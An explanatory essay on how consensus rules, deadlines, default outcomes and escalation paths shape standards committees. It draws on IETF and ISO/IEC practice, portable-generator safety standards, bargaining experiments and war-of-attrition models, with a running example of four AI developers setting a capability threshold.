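# How consensus rules, deadlines and escalation shape the outcome of multi-party standard-setting

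## The parties, the rules and the outcomes of a standards committee

A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition from HZN, Croatia's national standards body, also requires that the text rest on consensus and that a recognised body approve it. A standard-setting body is an organisation in which several parties write such a text together. Some are global, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while others are consortia of a few firms that maintain the standard for a single kind of plug or disc. Yates and Murphy explain that most industrial standards are voluntary and come from private organisations that are neither regulators nor firms. The practice of having a technical committee work towards consensus goes back to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century. OpenAI said in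 September 2026 that it was working with two rivals on such a body for artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The membership of standards committees varies widely. When UL, an American safety-testing organisation, revised its standard for portable generators, it drew on a 37-member task group that included makers of generators and engines, trade associations, academics, state and federal government, labour and fire services (UL, 2019). Some members cannot vote. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), for example, sat on UL's generator panel as non-voting members, according to CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* (2013). Membership can also change over time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that run the internet, began in 1986 as a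 gathering of mainly academic and government researchers. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, found that people from private-sector organisations made up roughly half of IETF participants in 1993 and over 80 percent by 2001.

### Common gains and private stakes

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the members' problem as a game between two firms, each with its own design. Both do better if they adopt the same design than if each uses its own, and once one firm has settled on a design, the other gains nothing by choosing a different one. Either design could therefore become the standard, but the firm whose design wins earns something extra. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. A meeting will settle the matter if the extra benefit is small,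 but if it is large, each firm pushes hard for its own design and both may wait a long time for the benefits of a shared standard.

The extra benefit has several sources. A firm with many products already in use wants a standard that spares it a costly redesign. A firm that is ahead in development wants a standard it can implement first, and its rivals may try to block or delay that standard until they catch up. Patent holders hope to collect royalties. These interests also get in the way of technical discussion. Farrell and Simcoe point out that where performance is hard to measure, members grow sceptical of what an interested party says about its own design. Some firms do not want a common standard at all. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) treats compatibility with rivals as a strategic choice on which firms in the same industry may differ.

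Most of this research concerns compatibility standards, which make products work together. Safety standards give firms a different mix of motives. A common safety limit can protect a careful firm from being undercut by a careless one, and it may lead a regulator to hold off on intervening. Meeting the limit also costs some firms more than others, so they argue over its level much as they would over a protocol.

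### The four procedural features

A committee's output depends on what its members want and on the procedure they bargain under. Four features of that procedure matter here.

The decision rule is the share of parties that must support a text before the body adopts it. According to ISO/IEC (1994), a guide from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, at least 75 percent of the national bodies voting had to approve an international standard before it could be published. Most accredited bodies ask for a supermajority and a formal reply to every good-faith objection. They call their aim consensus, which in most rulebooks is weaker than unanimity.

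A deadline is a date by which the members must agree or lose the chance to make their own standard. The ISO/IEC procedures list timeliness as an objective, but that is not a deadline, because a committee can miss it without consequence.

The default outcome is what applies if the parties reach no agreement. Often every firm carries on as before, but sometimes a regulator writes the rule instead.

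The escalation path is the set of rules for taking an unresolved dispute to a more senior or outside decision-maker. These rules cover who may escalate, when, to whom and at what cost, and how binding the decision is. The decision-maker can be useful without being an expert. In Farrell and Simcoe's model in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a neutral party who knows nothing about the quality of the proposals can still improve matters by breaking a deadlock.

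The IETF has a decision rule, a deadline, a default outcome and an escalation process, all in a fairly mild form. Its decision rule is "rough consensus", which implies support from well over 51 percent of a working group's active participants, and the group's chair judges whether it has been reached. A draft expires after six months, but its authors can renew it by submitting a revision, so the deadline rarely forces a decision. If the group never agrees, the default is that no official standard appears, although the authors may be able to publish their ideas as an "informational" or "experimental" document without the IETF's endorsement. Texts that a chair has passed go to a steering group of about twenty people, most of them longtime participants. The steering group reviews each text, invites comments from the whole community, considers appeals, and can send the text back to the working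 group.

These features interact. The decision rule determines whose support the text needs, and each of those members compares the text with the default outcome. A deadline limits how long they can put off choosing between the two, and an escalation path may give the final decision to someone else.

### How to judge the result

One can ask five things about a committee's work: whether it agreed, how long it took, how strict the standard is, how good it is, and whether members comply with it afterwards.

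Agreement comes in degrees. Farrell and Simcoe note that committees that cannot settle a point sometimes publish a "framework" that leaves it open, or a text with options that each vendor can choose from. In a simple count of adopted texts, these would appear as full successes.

Simcoe measured how long standards take by following IETF drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 from first submission to last revision. New standards took 774 days on average, while unendorsed documents took 595 days, although they went through the same publication process. Part of the gap may come from the greater complexity of standards. But Simcoe also found that delay on standards grew with the commercial stakes, measured by private-sector participation. Each additional percentage point of participation was associated with 7.8 more days, beyond any such association for the unendorsed documents.

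A standard's strictness is how much it demands of those who follow it, and its quality is how well it serves its purpose relative to its cost. A strict standard can be a poor one, since a demanding limit on the wrong quantity burdens firms and protects nobody. A slow committee does not necessarily write a better text either. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the members talk, so some delay is worthwhile, but members who hold out for their own design make the delay longer than it should be. Whether the later text is better depends on how the members overcome opposition. If they fit everyone's conflicting demands into the design, much of the technical gain can disappear.

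Standard-setting bodies typically cannot enforce the standards they publish, and Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a broad vote serves partly to signal that members intend to adopt the text. For compatibility standards this is often enough, because a product that departs from the common protocol cannot connect to the others. Safety standards lack this incentive, and a firm that ignores one may even save money. The evidence from internet committees is therefore a better guide to how members bargain than to whether they comply.

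### Two standards for one machine

Portable generators show how much these measures can differ. Their engines give off carbon monoxide, which kills people who run a generator indoors or too near a house. The Commission began work on a federal rule in 2006. UL issued a generator standard, UL 2201, in March 2009, but in 2013 the Commission's staff were still recommending that someone develop requirements on carbon monoxide emissions.

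According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), the Commission proposed a mandatory rule in November 2016 that would have cut carbon monoxide emissions by about 75 percent for the smallest machines and about 90 percent for the largest. Within seventeen months, two voluntary standards addressed the hazard. UL published a new edition of UL 2201 in January 2018 that limited emissions. In April, the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association published its own standard, G300, which relies on a sensor that shuts the engine off when the gas builds up.

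Both standards performed well in simulations, but UL 2201 performed better. CPSC staff analysed more than 140,000 simulations of 511 deaths. The agency reported that generators built to UL 2201 would have averted nearly 100 percent of the deaths, and those built to G300 nearly 87 percent. How to measure quality was also in dispute. The trade announcement *ANSI/PGMA G300 Revised Standard Reduces Carbon Monoxide Risks to Avoid Injuries* gives the manufacturers' figure for their shutoff technology as 99 percent, but that figure covers only generators running indoors where gas collects around the machine.

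The same staff study found that some conforming generators were on sale but that compliance across the market was low. Consumer Reports (2023), a consumer organisation, credited the two standards with better technology but said that deaths had not substantially decreased. Deaths averaged 85 a year from 2017 to 2019, which is weak evidence against the standards because they appeared only in 2018 and older machines stay in use for years. The industry had agreed on two standards, at least one of them very effective, but most of the benefit existed only in simulation. Under American law, where an industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the Commission can impose its own rule only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or that substantial compliance is unlikely.

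The dates also suggest that the default outcome mattered. Both carbon monoxide standards followed a federal proposal, and the manufacturers lowered their shutoff thresholds in December 2023, eight months after CPSC proposed a second, tougher rule. This sequence does not prove that the proposals caused the changes. The federal rule had no legal deadline, and a 2025 CPSC agenda still listed it as incomplete.

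### Four developers and one threshold

A small invented example shows what each procedural feature does. Four AI developers, A, B, C and D, have to choose a single number, t, which is the score from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous capability at which safeguards become mandatory. A lower t is stricter because safeguards start at a lower level of capability. A would like t to be 20, B 30, C 50 and D 80. Each developer loses one point for every unit between the adopted t and its preferred value. If they adopt no standard, each loses 25 points.

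A developer whose preferred value is x loses |t − x| points under a standard at t. It prefers that standard to no standard whenever |t − x| is less than 25.

When a rule requires certain parties' support, the bargaining zone is the set of texts that all of them prefer to the default outcome. It is the overlap between the ranges each would accept. If only A and C are negotiating and both must agree, A prefers any t below 45 to having no standard, and C prefers any t between 25 and 75. The zone therefore runs from 25, where C is indifferent, to 45, where A is indifferent.

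| Outcome | A's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| t = 25 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| t = 35 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| t = 45 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| t = 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No standard | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Together, the pair lose 30 points under any standard in the zone and 50 without one. Agreement therefore gains them 20 points, and the choice of t only determines how they divide that gain. At 35 each developer gains 10, while at 26 A gains 19 and C gains 1. As in the battle of the sexes, both gain from agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement. The existence of a zone makes a deal possible, but it does not determine which t the two will pick or whether they will agree at all.

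The zone also depends on how much each party would lose by having no standard. If each lost only 10 points, A would accept nothing above 30 and C nothing below 40, so there would be no zone. When two parties would lose the same amount, a zone exists only if their preferred values are less than twice that amount apart.

The example leaves out a great deal, including bluffing and uncertainty about the test. A and C know each other's numbers, but a real developer could pretend its limit was tighter than it is. If C convinced A that it would walk away from anything below 40, A might settle for 42 even though 30 was available. Nobody in the example doubts what the test measures, but real developers may be unsure which score marks a dangerous model.

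The committee here also negotiates only one issue, the value of t. A real committee would have to decide which safeguards apply, who runs the test and when the rule takes effect, so its members could trade concessions across issues. For example, A might accept a t of 50 if C accepted outside testers, but they can't make that deal when t is the only issue.

The most serious omission is the effect on people outside the committee. The points measure only what the developers lose, so a t of 44 counts as a gain for both A and C even if it exposes the public to a risk they would refuse. UL's task group at least included the fire services.

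## What consensus means and what a veto does

Under unanimity, a body adopts a text only if every party agrees, so each party holds a veto. Most standards bodies require only consensus, which is weaker. The International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO share a formal definition of it. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the Commission's online dictionary, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

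### The rulebooks

Under the ISO/IEC (2026) procedures for technical committees, opposition counts as sustained if members voice it at minuted meetings, an important part of the concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The committee's leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". They may record the objection and proceed, and the objectors may appeal. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of consensus, under which sustained opposition from an important interest means there is no consensus.

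Once the committee has finished, ISO/IEC switches to a supermajority ballot. National bodies vote on the draft, and vote again if technical changes follow. A text passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit is the stricter condition, since it requires 75 percent in favour. When other national bodies vote too, the two-thirds condition stops them from carrying a text that many of the committee's own members reject.

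The IETF has no ballot. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) explains that rough consensus requires the working group to answer every technical objection, though the group need not satisfy the objector. The chair can declare rough consensus once the group has considered an objection and made an informed decision that it has been answered or is too minor to stop the work. If a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until the group answers the warning. Five active experts can also prevail over a hundred people whom an objector has recruited, provided the group has already answered the objection and the newcomers have nothing to add.

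Resnick rejects head counts as a test of consensus, including the 51 percent mark in older IETF guidance, but concedes that many IETF practices fall short of this principle. The Open Group, an industry consortium, also sets no fixed percentage or quorum in its *Guidance on Decision-Making*, and requires only sufficient evidence of consensus. US law on negotiated rulemaking defines consensus as unanimity unless the committee chooses another definition.

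Among governments, consensus is more common in practice than on paper. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, reproduce figures on environmental agreements in which consensus made up 20 percent of the formal decision rules but 58 percent of those in actual use. Qualified majority voting made up 22 percent of the formal rules and 8 percent of those in use. Governments that could have outvoted a member apparently often preferred to seek agreement.

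### The chair's power

In both ISO/IEC and the IETF, it is mainly the chair who decides whether an objection is sustained, important or answered. In ISO/IEC, the committee's leadership is entirely responsible for this judgement and also decides case by case which interests count as concerned. If the chair is unsure about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to move it forward.

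Suppose developers A, B and C agree on a threshold of 40 and D objects. The chair has to look for a text that D can accept if they regard D as an important part of the industry, but can record the objection and move on if they regard D as a lone objector. The outcome may therefore differ even though the arguments and the numbers are the same.

The chair also chooses the questions. Resnick points out that asking whether everyone is happy with a choice brings out many objections, while asking whether anyone cannot live with it brings out only the serious ones. IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an option, to gauge support without appearing to hold a vote. Resnick warns that the wording of the questions, and even their order, can have huge effects on the result.

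Appeals limit this power, but an appeals body has to work out what the group discussed and whether it answered the objection. Resnick expects that to be very hard in the worst disputes. The ballot is a stronger check on an ISO/IEC chair, since national bodies can still vote down a text after the chair has found consensus on it.

### Four developers under two rules

In the running example, A, B, C and D want the threshold t at 20, 30, 50 and 80, and each loses 25 points if there is no standard. If a developer votes yes whenever a text leaves it no worse off than having no standard, each accepts any t within 25 points of its preference. A accepts at most 45 and D at least 55, so there is no bargaining zone under unanimity, although B and C would both accept any t from 45 to 55.

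If three votes out of four are enough, the body can leave out either A or D. Without D, the others can adopt anything from 25 to 45, the range A and C both accept, because B accepts all of it too. Without A, the others can adopt only 55, because D accepts nothing lower and B accepts nothing higher. The other two possible trios include both A and D, so they cannot agree on any number.

The result then turns on who proposes. Suppose one developer makes a single proposal, and the body has no standard if it fails.

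| Proposer | Best proposal | Votes in favour | Loss of the outvoted developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | A, B, C | D loses 55 |
| B | 30 | A, B, C | D loses 50 |
| C | 45 or 55 | A, B, C or B, C, D | D loses 35, or A loses 35 |
| D | 55 | B, C, D | A loses 35 |

The threshold can be 25 or 55 under the same preferences and decision rule. C is equally content with 45 and 55, so it can choose which of its rivals to outvote. D gains nothing even from its own best proposal, because it loses 25 points whether the threshold is 55 or there is no standard. If a failed proposal led to another round, each developer would compare the offer with what it expected to get in that round, and some would hold out for more.

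The three-vote rule removes the veto only from A and D, whose preferences lie at the edges. B and C belong to both possible majorities, so either can still block any proposal.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

When A proposes and D is outvoted, D ends up 30 points worse off than if the body had never met. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules around this danger in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) summarizes the theory and tests part of it. In the theory, someone choosing a committee's decision rule doesn't know which side of future disputes they will be on, and they face two costs. The external cost is the harm from decisions that go against them. It is greatest when any single member can act for the whole committee, and it falls to zero under unanimity,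 because they can then block anything that would harm them. The decision cost is the time and effort spent bargaining. It is highest under unanimity, because every member can withhold agreement to extract concessions.

If k of the n members must agree, the external cost E(k) falls as k rises, reaching zero at k = n, while the haggling cost H(k) rises. The best k minimizes E(k) + H(k) and may be well short of unanimity. Where an adverse decision could do great harm, E is large and the best k is higher. The calculation covers only people who have a vote, so even unanimity does not guarantee protection for people outside the committee.

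Some economists object that unanimity also blocks projects that would bring large gains to most members and small losses to a few. Miller and Vanberg reply that such a project always leaves enough gain to compensate the losers, so some version of it could win everyone's support. This is true in the example if the developers can transfer points to one another. With no standard, the four lose 100 points in total, and with t at 40 they lose 80. That threshold leaves D 15 points worse off than no standard and B and C 15 points better off each. If B and C each give D 8 points, all four come out ahead. But they would first have to agree on who gives points and how many, and Buchanan and Tullock expected a veto to encourage this kind of haggling.

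### What happened in the laboratory

A veto does not obviously make people tougher, because someone might accept an offer more readily under unanimity to avoid being the one person who blocks the deal. Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 Oxford students, who bargained in groups of three over how to divide £20. In each round the members voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and a new round began. A proposal needed two of the three votes to pass for half the students, and all three for the rest. They played 15 periods for money, with new partners each time.

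In theory, neither majority rule nor unanimity causes delay. A member who rejects an offer can expect on average a third of the 90 percent that remains, so the proposer must offer 30 percent of the original sum to win a vote. The proposer needs one other vote under majority rule and keeps 70 percent, but needs two under unanimity and keeps 40 percent.

In the experiment, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Part of this gap arises because unanimity requires two other people to accept instead of one. But individual students were also more demanding under unanimity. They refused offers of roughly the theoretical price 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent under majority rule. The rule made no difference to how often they refused more generous offers.

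Miller and Vanberg suggest that a member who rejects an offer under majority rule risks being left out of the next one, while a member with a veto does not. In the last ten periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under majority rule did give one member nothing, while nearly every proposal under unanimity gave all three at least 30 percent. Both of Buchanan and Tullock's costs appeared, although the gap in passage rates was only modestly significant (p = 0.04) and the test may overstate its significance. In a follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg again found more delay under unanimity, in both small and large groups.

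Unlike those students, committee members can talk to each other. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, gave groups of five students 250 tokens to divide under unanimity, with a fifth of the total lost after each failure. In half the sessions, members could send messages to everyone or to chosen individuals before the proposal. In the last five of 15 games, the first proposal failed 44 percent of the time without messages and 7 percent with them. Groups without messages lost 15 percent of the tokens to delay, compared with 1 percent for groups with messages. In the first game, groups without messages failed only 6 percent of the time, but their proposers asked for more as they gained experience, and equal splits fell from 44 percent of first proposals to under 8 percent.

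Most of the messages went to the whole group, and 80 percent of the conversations included appeals to fairness. When members could send messages, 94 percent of the proposals that passed immediately were exact equal splits. Under majority rule, however, Agranov and Tergiman found in *Communication in multilateral bargaining* that communication increased the proposer's share, which they attribute largely to members competing for a place in the winning coalition. In the experiment in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, public messages led to more coalitions that included everyone, and private messages led to more coalitions of a bare majority.

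A committee choosing a safety threshold would probably benefit less from talk than these students did. An equal split of tokens is easy to recognise as fair, but the developers' preferences have a midpoint of 50, a mean of 45 and a median of 40, so each developer could argue for the formula that suited it. Talk also can't create a bargaining zone between A and D unless it changes what one of them wants or believes, or leads to a different kind of deal.

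Allowing a single dissenter may be enough to avoid the worst haggling. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models a negotiation in which each party can announce a minimum share before every round, and the announcement binds it with some probability. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all parties make extreme demands and hope that the others' commitments fail. If commitments are unlikely enough to hold, every equilibrium involves wasteful delay. When all but one must agree, the delay disappears because the proposer can leave out whoever demands most, so the parties compete to avoid being left out. But the model is about dividing a sum, where any party can be left out. In the threshold example, the other developers need both B and C, so those two could still make extreme demands under the three-vote rule.

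Majority rule also has a drawback when members would gain by waiting. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman ran experiments in which the sum to be divided could grow. Their results supported the prediction that members under majority rule, unlike members with a veto, settle too early because they fear being left out of a later deal. This finding is relevant to technical committees if proposals improve while the members talk, as they do in Simcoe's model.

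### The weakest-standard argument

Critics of consensus often claim that it produces the weakest standard any member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the claim a careful form, the "law of the least ambitious program". As Hovi and Sprinz reconstruct it, the argument rests on these premises:

1. A decision needs the consent of every party to which it will apply.
2. Each party judges a proposal by its expected consequences.
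3. Each party cares only about its own gains and losses.
4. The parties consider the measure on its own merits, separately from other business.
5. If they fail to agree, each goes on deciding for itself.

It follows that the parties can adopt nothing stricter than the least enthusiastic of them will accept.

This conclusion is narrower than the popular claim. Take A and C alone, with their zone from 25 to 45. The argument rules out a t below 25, which C, the less enthusiastic of the two, would refuse. It does not imply that C gets the 50 it would like, which A would veto. Strict and lax parties alike can veto a standard that goes too far in the other's direction. C could insist on 50 only if A needed a standard more badly. If A stood to lose 60 points without one, for example, it would accept anything up to 80.

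A different party can also hold the veto after a measure is adopted. Hovi and Sprinz note that if a measure stays in force until the parties agree to change it, the most enthusiastic party can block its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but no member could lift them alone once they were in place.

Package deals get around the fourth premise. Suppose A gains 8 points from the use of outside testers and D loses 2, while D gains 8 points from a later starting date and A loses 2. At a t of 50, A and D would each lose 30 points on the threshold alone. With both concessions, each loses 24, one point less than with no standard. B and C already accept 50, so if they don't mind either concession, all four agree to the package, although they could not have agreed on any threshold alone. Such deals can lower the standard's quality.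 Resnick condemns "horse-trading", in which two members drop their objections to each other's proposals, because it leaves two technical problems unanswered instead of one.

Side payments, like the 16 points B and C gave D earlier, change what the reluctant party stands to lose. They can also work indirectly, by going to the reluctant party's allies. When European governments negotiated limits on large combustion plants under unanimity in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated its former allies until it was isolated, and it then made concessions it had the legal power to refuse.

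Vague wording is a worse response. All four developers might sign a text that requires safeguards "at a dangerous level of capability", but A could read that as 20 and D as 80. Each would then keep applying its own threshold, much as it would with no standard. Under a more candid ISO/IEC option, a committee that cannot resolve its technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document, while it continues working towards an international standard.

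A default that the lax party dislikes can tighten the standard much more. If D would lose 40 points without a standard instead of 25, perhaps because a regulator would then step in, D would still have a veto but would accept any t of 40 or above. All four parties could then agree on anything from 40 to 45, which is far stricter than the 80 D wants.

A party loses its veto if the decision rule changes from unanimity to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz describe European negotiations on catalytic converters that stalled over small cars under unanimity in the late 1980s. An ambitious agreement became possible after the governments moved to majority voting, though other factors also contributed. Even under unanimity, a party has a real veto only if the others cannot proceed without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force after the United States had repudiated it.

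In a voluntary body, A, B and C can publish a threshold of 30 over D's objection, but D can ignore it. If much of the danger comes from D's models, or if the others won't accept burdens that D avoids, D can still prevent the standard from having its effect even though it can no longer block the text. D would lose 50 points by complying with a threshold of 30 and 35 points by complying with a threshold of 45. A majority that needs D's cooperation therefore has a reason to make concessions, even though it could outvote D.

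## Deadlock as a waiting contest

In the earlier examples, B and C could pay D for its support, or D could trade its objection for a later starting date. Members of many committees can do neither. Farrell and Simcoe point out that consumers seldom take part, so firms that paid each other to accept a standard could face antitrust trouble. Payments would also encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them, and a promise to support a future standard is hard to enforce. Compromise may be impossible too, because two technical designs often have no workable midpoint.

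If each side can also block the other's design, each can only wait. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which delay hurts both sides and the one that waits longer gets its way. Biologists have used the same model for contests between animals, and economists for strikes.

### The simplest case

Suppose two firms each have a design, and the committee adopts one firm's design as soon as the other concedes. Winning is worth V more to each firm than losing, and each month of delay costs each firm c.

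A firm deciding whether to hold out for a short additional time, dt, weighs the cost of waiting, c·dt, against the expected benefit. If its rival concedes at a rate of λ a month, the chance of a concession in that time is λ·dt. The firm gains V if the rival concedes, so the expected benefit of holding out is λV·dt.

In the symmetric equilibrium this benefit must equal the cost. If it were larger, neither firm would ever concede, and if it were smaller, both would concede at once. So λV = c, which means each firm concedes at the rate λ = c/V. The contest ends when either firm concedes, so it ends at a rate of 2c/V, and the expected delay is V/(2c).

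With V = 12 and c = 1, each firm has roughly a one in twelve chance of conceding in any month, and the expected delay is six months. Doubling the stake to 24 doubles the expected delay. With the original stake, the firms are still deadlocked after a year about 14 percent of the time, and they can then expect to wait another six months, because what they have already spent does not affect their choice.

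The firms' expected losses from delay add up to the full amount they are fighting over. Each has an even chance of winning 12, an expected gain of 6, but also expects to lose 6 to delay. So each would do just as well by conceding on the first day, and an immediate coin toss would leave each 6 better off.

Each firm's rate of concession depends on its rival's stake, because it has to keep the rival indifferent between waiting and conceding. If one firm's stake rises to 24, the other concedes half as often, which counterintuitively makes the firm with more at stake more likely to lose. This is a reason to be wary of the symmetric formula when the parties are very unequal. In other equilibria, one firm never concedes and the other, expecting this, gives in immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this advantage in computers and AT&T in American telecommunications.

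A and C could get into a waiting contest over their threshold. Suppose each has built its safeguards around one number and will accept only that number or its rival's, so they can't split the difference at 35 as they normally could. If A holds out for 30 and C for 40, each does 10 points better by winning than by losing. If each also loses one point for every month of delay, the expected deadlock is five months. If A holds out for 26 and C for 44, the difference between winning and losing is 18 points and the expected deadlock is nine months. Including the points lost to delay, they then lose 48 points between them, compared with 30 for an immediate agreement and 50 for no standard.

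### Committees against markets

Firms can also skip the committee and bring their designs to market, hoping that others will follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two routes. In its model, firms in a committee talk before making any irrevocable choice. In the market they commit without talking, and they coordinate only if one moves first and the other follows. The committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed.

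They also studied a mixture in which firms negotiate but either may commit to its own design at any time. In the model, this works better than the committee alone. A firm that commits can end the deadlock by giving its rival a reason to follow.

Farrell and Simcoe note that an immediate coin toss does better than the committee in the symmetric version of the 1988 model. But everyone in that model already knows everything relevant, so they learn nothing by waiting. Engineers who object to settling a technical dispute by lot usually do so because they think one design is better.

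### Waiting as a test of quality

Farrell and Simcoe included that possibility in their 2012 model. Two sponsors each have a proposal and know the quality of only their own. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality q, its sponsor receives Wq and the other sponsor receives Lq, where W is larger than L. The strength of vested interest is v = (W − L)/L, so at v = 1 the winner gets twice as much as the loser. Both sponsors discount later payoffs at a rate r.

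A sponsor receives a share of its own proposal if it wins and a share of its rival's if it concedes, so the quality of its own proposal affects what it gets only if it wins. Sponsors with better proposals therefore gain more from winning and hold out longer, and in the symmetric equilibrium the better proposal always wins.

The drawback of a waiting contest is delay. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula for how long a sponsor holds out simplifies to t(q) = −(v/r)·ln(1 − q²). With v = 1 and a discount rate r of 10 percent a year, a sponsor with a proposal of quality 0.3 concedes after about eleven months, and one at 0.5 after nearly three years. A contest between sponsors at 0.80 and 0.85 would last about ten years, even though the committee would lose little by picking the weaker proposal.

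Greater impatience makes the sponsors settle sooner, but the total loss from delay stays the same because it depends on v, not r. Farrell and Simcoe conclude from this that if time is what separates good proposals from bad ones, more frequent meetings will do little to speed up agreement. They cite the International Electrotechnical Commission's 1994 annual report, according to which the time for approval and publication had fallen by 60 percent, while the earlier, technical stages took about as long as before.

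### The neutral tie-breaker

The contest may also include a neutral participant who has no proposal and knows nothing about the quality of either one, but can end the contest at any time by choosing one at random. This could be a member with the deciding vote or a customer large enough to start market adoption. It could also be an agency that will choose on a fixed date, though that case belongs with the effects of deadlines.

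Let q be the quality of the weakest proposal whose sponsor would still be holding out, and G(q) the average quality of all proposals at least that good. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile only while G(q) is greater than (1 + v)q. In the uniform example with v = 1, this holds until q reaches one third. That takes about 14 months at a 10 percent discount rate, after which the neutral participant should toss a coin.

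The table applies the model to the uniform example. The figures are the expected quality of the adopted proposal, discounted for delay.

| Procedure | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets three times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted contest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contest, then coin toss at the best time | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Better proposal, with no delay | 0.67 | 0.67 |

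Waiting beats an immediate coin toss when vested interest is moderate but does worse when vested interest is strong. The tie-breaker improves on both, because weak proposals drop out early and the coin toss cuts short what would be a long contest between two good ones. This doesn't hold for every distribution of quality. For some, it is best to intervene immediately, and for others it is best not to intervene at all.

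If the coin toss is held at the best time, expecting it does not make sponsors hold out when they would otherwise have conceded. With v = 1, a sponsor whose quality is 0.2 would receive 0.4L by winning. When it is due to concede, the rivals it could still be facing have an average quality of 0.6, so it can expect 0.6L by losing. It therefore prefers conceding to a toss it might win. Only sponsors with quality above one third prefer the toss, and they would have held out until then anyway.

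This result depends on both sponsors preferring either proposal to no standard. That assumption fails for A and D in the running example, since D would rather have no standard than any threshold below 55. The two proposals' qualities must also be independent. If they are closely related, a sponsor with a good proposal expects its rival to have one too, and waiting may no longer identify the better proposal.

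Quality must also be the only reason one sponsor waits longer than another. Small firms are often in more of a hurry than large ones, in which case the contest may favour the large firm's proposal whether or not it is better. For a safety standard, this seems the assumption most likely to fail, since a developer might hold out to avoid a rule that would be expensive for it.

The neutral participant must know how strong the vested interests are and care about the sponsors' combined payoff. Users outside the committee may weigh speed and quality differently, and supposedly neutral members can have interests of their own. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that members might refuse to adopt a standard openly chosen by lottery, and that a formal lottery could attract poor proposals, so they see more promise in letting neutral members break ties.

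In the model, a coin toss strengthens a sponsor's incentive to improve its proposal, provided rivals cannot see the improvement. The sponsor benefits from better quality only if it wins. It wins half the time with either a coin toss or a long contest, but the benefit arrives later in a long contest.

A committee can shorten the contest by reducing what is at stake. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, discusses changing patent policy and voting rules, starting earlier and including options in the standard. Starting early helps because firms have invested less in their own designs, though they also know less about which will work. The negotiators of the V.42 modem standard used options, putting both competing protocols into the text.

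### What members propose when they expect a deadlock

The discussion so far has assumed that the proposals already exist. In *The Politics of Compromise* (Bonatti and Rantakari, 2013), two members must develop them. Each first chooses a design anywhere between one member's ideal and the other's, and developing it takes effort and an uncertain amount of time. Intermediate designs are worth more to the pair in total, but nobody can merge two finished designs. If both members finish and adoption requires unanimity, they enter the war of attrition described above.

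Suppose the members expect the waiting contest to be as wasteful as it was in the simplest case. Once one member has finished a design, the other accepts it immediately, because it can expect to end up no better off by developing an alternative and waiting. Each member anticipates this and works on the design it likes best. The committee never visibly deadlocks, but its members have no reason to compromise because they expect a deadlock to be so wasteful.

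The same logic applies to A and C. If C expects a nine-month contest after answering A's 26 with 44, its expected loss is 24 points, the same as it would lose by accepting 26 on the first day. A therefore has no reason to open with 35.

If members instead expect that the second to finish a proposal will probably get its way, the first has to offer something attractive enough to discourage a counterproposal. A unanimity rule can therefore lead to anything from no compromise to too much, and two committees with identical rules can perform very differently if their members' expectations differ.

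Bonatti and Rantakari are less optimistic about neutral parties than Farrell and Simcoe. If an impartial mediator decides everything, each member still develops its favourite design, because the mediator can choose only among finished designs and gains too little by waiting for a second one. If the mediator only breaks ties, by picking the design with the higher total value, members compromise somewhat but not enough. The published version, Bonatti and Rantakari (2016), reports that rules favouring later proposals do better than always picking the best available proposal.

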